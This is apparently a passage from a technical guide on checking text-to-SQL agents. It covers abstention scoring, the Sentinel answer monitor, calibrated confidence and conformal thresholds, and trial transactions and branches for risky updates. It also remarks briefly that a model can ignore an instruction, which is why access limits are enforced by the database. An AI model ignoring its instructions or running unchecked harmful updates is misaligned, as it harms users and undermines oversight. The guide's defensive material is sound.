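The false rejection rate covers both reference queries and generated ones, but an agent submits only generated ones. The same paper's abstention experiment used only generated queries. Its results imply that synthetic execution rejected 21% of the correct queries and accepted 55% of the wrong ones across the three benchmarks, compared with 17% and 60% in the paper's main results. With either pair of rates, about 21% of accepted queries are wrong, because the differences nearly cancel out.

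### Putting a price on wrong answers

In that experiment, the system returned an answer only if the verifier accepted the query. Alrashed and colleagues scored it with a rule from TrustSQL:

score = (correct answers − X × wrong answers) / all questions

A refusal counts as zero, and X is the number of correct answers that one wrong answer cancels out.

| Condition for answering | Questions answered | Answers correct | Score, X = 1 | Score, X = 2 |
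|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73.0% | 0.459 | 0.189 |
| Direct critique accepts | 89.5% | 76.4% | 0.473 | 0.262 |
| Synthetic execution accepts | 72.2% | 79.5% | 0.426 | 0.278 |
| Either of these two accepts | 94.2% | 75.4% | 0.479 | 0.247 |
| Both accept, and so does the round trip | 59.2% | 83.1% | 0.392 | 0.292 |

With X = 1, the best condition adds only 0.02 to the score, and the strictest lowers it because it loses too many correct answers. The strictest condition scores higher than no check once X exceeds about 1.4. At X = 2, it raises the score from 0.189 to 0.292.

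The strictest condition still lets through one wrong answer for every 4.9 correct ones. If the penalty for a wrong answer, X, is higher than 4.9, refusing every question would score better. Alrashed and colleagues give 10 as an example of a high-stakes penalty, and at that level the strictest condition scores −0.51. So these verifiers are useful only when mistakes do little harm.

Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, apply a similar scoring rule to one answer at a time. If an answer is right with probability p, delivering it earns p − (1 − p)X on average. Withholding it earns nothing, so the agent should deliver it only if

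p ≥ X / (1 + X).

This is Chow's rule. The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.8 for a penalty of 4 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. A BIRD query that passes synthetic execution is correct about 64% of the time by the benchmark's own labels, which is enough only for the 0.5 threshold.

Song and colleagues built a monitor called Sentinel around this rule and tested it on questions about intensive-care records. It uses two small classifiers whose inputs are the agent's reasoning, its SQL and the database's responses. One estimates whether the database can answer the question, and can reject the question before the agent takes its first step. The other estimates whether the answer is correct.

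With GPT-4o and a penalty of 1, Sentinel raised the score from 0.08 to 0.24. The agent answered fewer questions (55%, down from 84%), but more of its answers were right (69%, up from 54%). Refusing everything would have scored 0.03, because refusing earned a point on the few questions the database couldn't answer. At a penalty of 9, the agent scored −3.02 without Sentinel and 0.03 with it, because Sentinel withheld nearly everything. All five models in the study are now old, and a current agent should clear the higher thresholds more often.

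### Time and model calls

In the tests by Alrashed and colleagues, direct critique took one model call and 8 seconds, the round trip took two calls and 41 seconds, and synthetic execution took two calls and 51 seconds. Running both slower checks in sequence takes four calls, over 90 seconds and about 27,000 tokens. Neither check uses the other's output, so an agent could run them at the same time and wait about 51 seconds, though it would use just as many tokens.

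A manager might accept that delay for a figure in an annual report, but probably not for every question in a conversation. The agent can reserve the slow checks for answers that someone will act on without checking them. Monitoring can also save time, because an agent that gives up early takes fewer steps. At a penalty of 1, Sentinel cut 13–28% of the agents' steps with little or no loss in score.

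### Where the probability comes from

Chow's rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers rated at 80% are right. A model's own confidence scores can be badly calibrated. Richardson had GPT-4o-mini review its queries, revise them if necessary and give each a confidence score. Nearly all the scores were at least 90%, but only 47% of the queries were correct.

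Richardson got much better probabilities by combining the scores of judges from two providers and fitting them to known results. On average, his probabilities differed from the actual success rate by three percentage points. Still, few answers may qualify even when the probabilities are well calibrated. With all his signals and a target of at most 30% errors, the system could answer 27% of the BIRD questions, and 24% of those answers were wrong. With a target of 20%, it could answer only 9%. When it used agreement among a model's repeated answers instead, it couldn't meet either target on any group of questions. The generator was right less than half the time, so the system could answer more questions with a stronger one.

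Venkat and Anjali tested a score already used in their product. Its designers had chosen the weights by judgement, and on BIRD it withheld 43.7% of wrong answers but also 35.7% of correct ones. The main fault was a penalty for any unsupported claim in the written answer, because the agent often added such claims as commentary around a correct number.

They replaced the score with a simpler rule, fixed before they generated any answers for the Spider test:

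- Show the answer if at least four of five samples agree and no other check finds a fault.
- Show it with a warning if only three agree, or if a minor check finds a fault.
- Withhold it if fewer agree, or if the query has a serious fault such as a missing table.

On Spider, the share of correct answers withheld fell from 49.0% to 8.8%, but the share of wrong answers withheld also fell, from 54.8% to 35.6%. Answers shown without a warning were right 95.7% of the time, compared with 92.6% for all answers. Agreement without the extra checks withheld the same share of wrong answers and only 3.7% of correct ones. A language model graded the answers, so small differences between these rules may not be reliable.

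Conformal risk control sets the threshold in a way that comes with a guarantee. A company labels a set of calibration questions and tries different confidence thresholds. A threshold is acceptable if

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.10,

where n is the number of calibration questions and k is how many of them would get a wrong answer. With 254 questions, at most 24 may go wrong. On average, at most 10% of new questions will then get a wrong answer, provided that they come from the same source as the calibration questions.

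Liu and colleagues show how much this guarantee depends on the labels. They calibrated two models for a risk of 10%, judging correctness by results on one database per schema. When SQL experts judged the answers, the risk was 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for the other. The guarantee also counts refusals as harmless. If an agent answers half of all questions and 10% of all questions get a wrong answer, 20% of the answers it gives are wrong. A company should calibrate on its own questions, with answers that people have checked, and measure the error rate among the answers delivered.

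### Queries that change data

INSERT adds rows to a table, UPDATE changes them and DELETE removes them. These statements usually return only a count of the rows affected, so comparing the results of two statements reveals little about whether they made the same change. One update might cancel Ada's order and another might cancel Ben's, and both would report one changed row.

The comparison has to be between databases. Two statements U1 and U2 are equivalent if

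U1(D) = U2(D) for every legal database D,

where U(D) is the entire database after the statement has run. That includes other tables, because deleting a customer may also delete their orders if the schema has a rule to that effect.

Suppose the manager asks the agent to cancel all pending orders from test accounts, and it writes two versions:

```sql
-- Update 1
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
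WHERE status = 'pending' AND customer_id IN
  (SELECT id FROM customers WHERE type = 'test');

-- Update 2
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE status = 'pending' AND customer_id IN
  (SELECT customer_id FROM customers WHERE type = 'test');
```

The customers table has no customer_id column, but Update 2 runs without an error because SQL uses the column of that name in orders, the table being updated. The condition then compares each order's customer_id with itself, so if there is even one test account, Update 2 cancels every pending order that has a customer. If Ada, a test account, and Ben, a regular customer, each have one pending order, Update 1 cancels only Ada's, while Update 2 cancels both.

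#### Which tools can compare updates

SQLWitness, ParSEval, VeriEQL and QED all compare the results of queries, not the states of databases. For a simple update, an agent can get around this by writing a query that returns the table as it would look afterwards:

```sql
SELECT id, customer_id, total,
  CASE WHEN status = 'pending' AND customer_id IN
         (SELECT id FROM customers WHERE type = 'test')
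       THEN 'cancelled' ELSE status END AS status
FROM orders;
```

After doing the same for Update 2, it can give both queries to SQLWitness, which accepts any SQL that the database system can run. This covers changes to one table, but not changes that the schema's rules may then cause in other tables.

Researchers have also developed formal methods for statements that change data. *Verifying Equivalence of Database-Driven Applications* (2017) derives a logical formula for the state of the database after one or more inserts, deletes or updates. *Synthesizing Database Programs for Schema Refactoring* (2019) treats an application as a set of functions that either query or update the database, and generates a new version of the application when the schema changes. Both deal with whole applications for which a programmer has already written the original code, whereas an agent with a new request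 has no original code.

Benchmarks for this kind of task use tests written for each task. *SWE-SQL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses SQL problems from Stack Overflow, including some that change data or schemas. Comparing outputs would reject valid solutions, so annotators wrote a script for each task that checks whether the solution has the required effect. The 530 PostgreSQL tasks also come with 643 statements to prepare the databases and 287 to clean up afterwards. To test the scripts, the annotators put errors into the SQL and checked that the scripts caught them. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) also uses executable tests for tasks with INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE. In both benchmarks, a harmful side effect can go unnoticed if nobody wrote a test for it.

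#### Trying the change first

A transaction is a group of statements that the database system applies together or not at all. An agent can start one, run the update, list the rows that changed and then undo everything with a rollback. For Update 2, the list would include Ben's order, and the manager could see the mistake without reading any SQL. A trial run like this also reveals broken constraints and deletions that spread to other tables.

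For an update that will run only once, a trial on the real data is better evidence than a test on invented data because it shows what the update will do. But leaving the trial's transaction open during review can block other users from changing the same rows, so the agent should roll it back and run the approved update in a new transaction. The data may change between the two runs, so the agent should commit the update only if it changes the same rows in the same way as the trial the manager saw.

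Longer experiments need a copy of the database. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) studies database branches, which are writable copies that share their unchanged data with the original. In one example, an agent adds a loyalty tier to each customer and finds that nearly everyone is in the lowest tier. It goes back to the branch it made before filling in the tiers, tries new thresholds there and merges the version that passes its tests.

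Ordinary transactions can't keep several such versions open side by side, and full copies duplicate all the data. Branches can be slow, though. Compared with Dolt, another branching database system, Neon was 25 times slower to create a branch and 1,500 times slower to switch between branches. Dolt's reads became between 5 and 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. An agent that tests a single update needs only one branch, so these delays matter mainly for agents that explore many alternatives.

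*Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (2025) describes a data platform where each run writes to its own branch by default. The platform merges the new tables into the production data in one step, and only if the whole run succeeds. If a run fails halfway, other users never see a mixture of old and new tables. Users can also return to an earlier version after a merge.

Undoing a change in the database doesn't undo its effects elsewhere. If cancelling an order causes another system to send the customer a refund, rolling back the cancellation won't bring the money back. Similarly, *DeltaBox* (2026), which saves and restores an agent's working environment, can't restore anything outside it, so a write to a remote database must be made in a transaction there, delayed until the agent is sure, or reversed by a second action. A trial run should therefore take place with the connections to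 payment and email systems switched off.

### Permission and meaning

A read-only account prevents an agent from cancelling Ben's order, but it doesn't make the agent's answers correct. The agent that Venkat and Anjali tested could only read the database, and about 27% of its BIRD answers were still wrong by their first set of labels. Under a more lenient relabelling, 17% were wrong. Candidates A and B read the same columns of the same tables, so any permission that allows one also allows the other.

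A query can correctly translate a question that the user has no right to ask, such as one about salaries. The database system should enforce access limits through the account the agent uses, because a model can misjudge a request or ignore an instruction. These limits don't prevent Update 2, because permission to edit orders covers Ben's order as well as Ada's. Whoever approves the update therefore needs to see the rows it will change.
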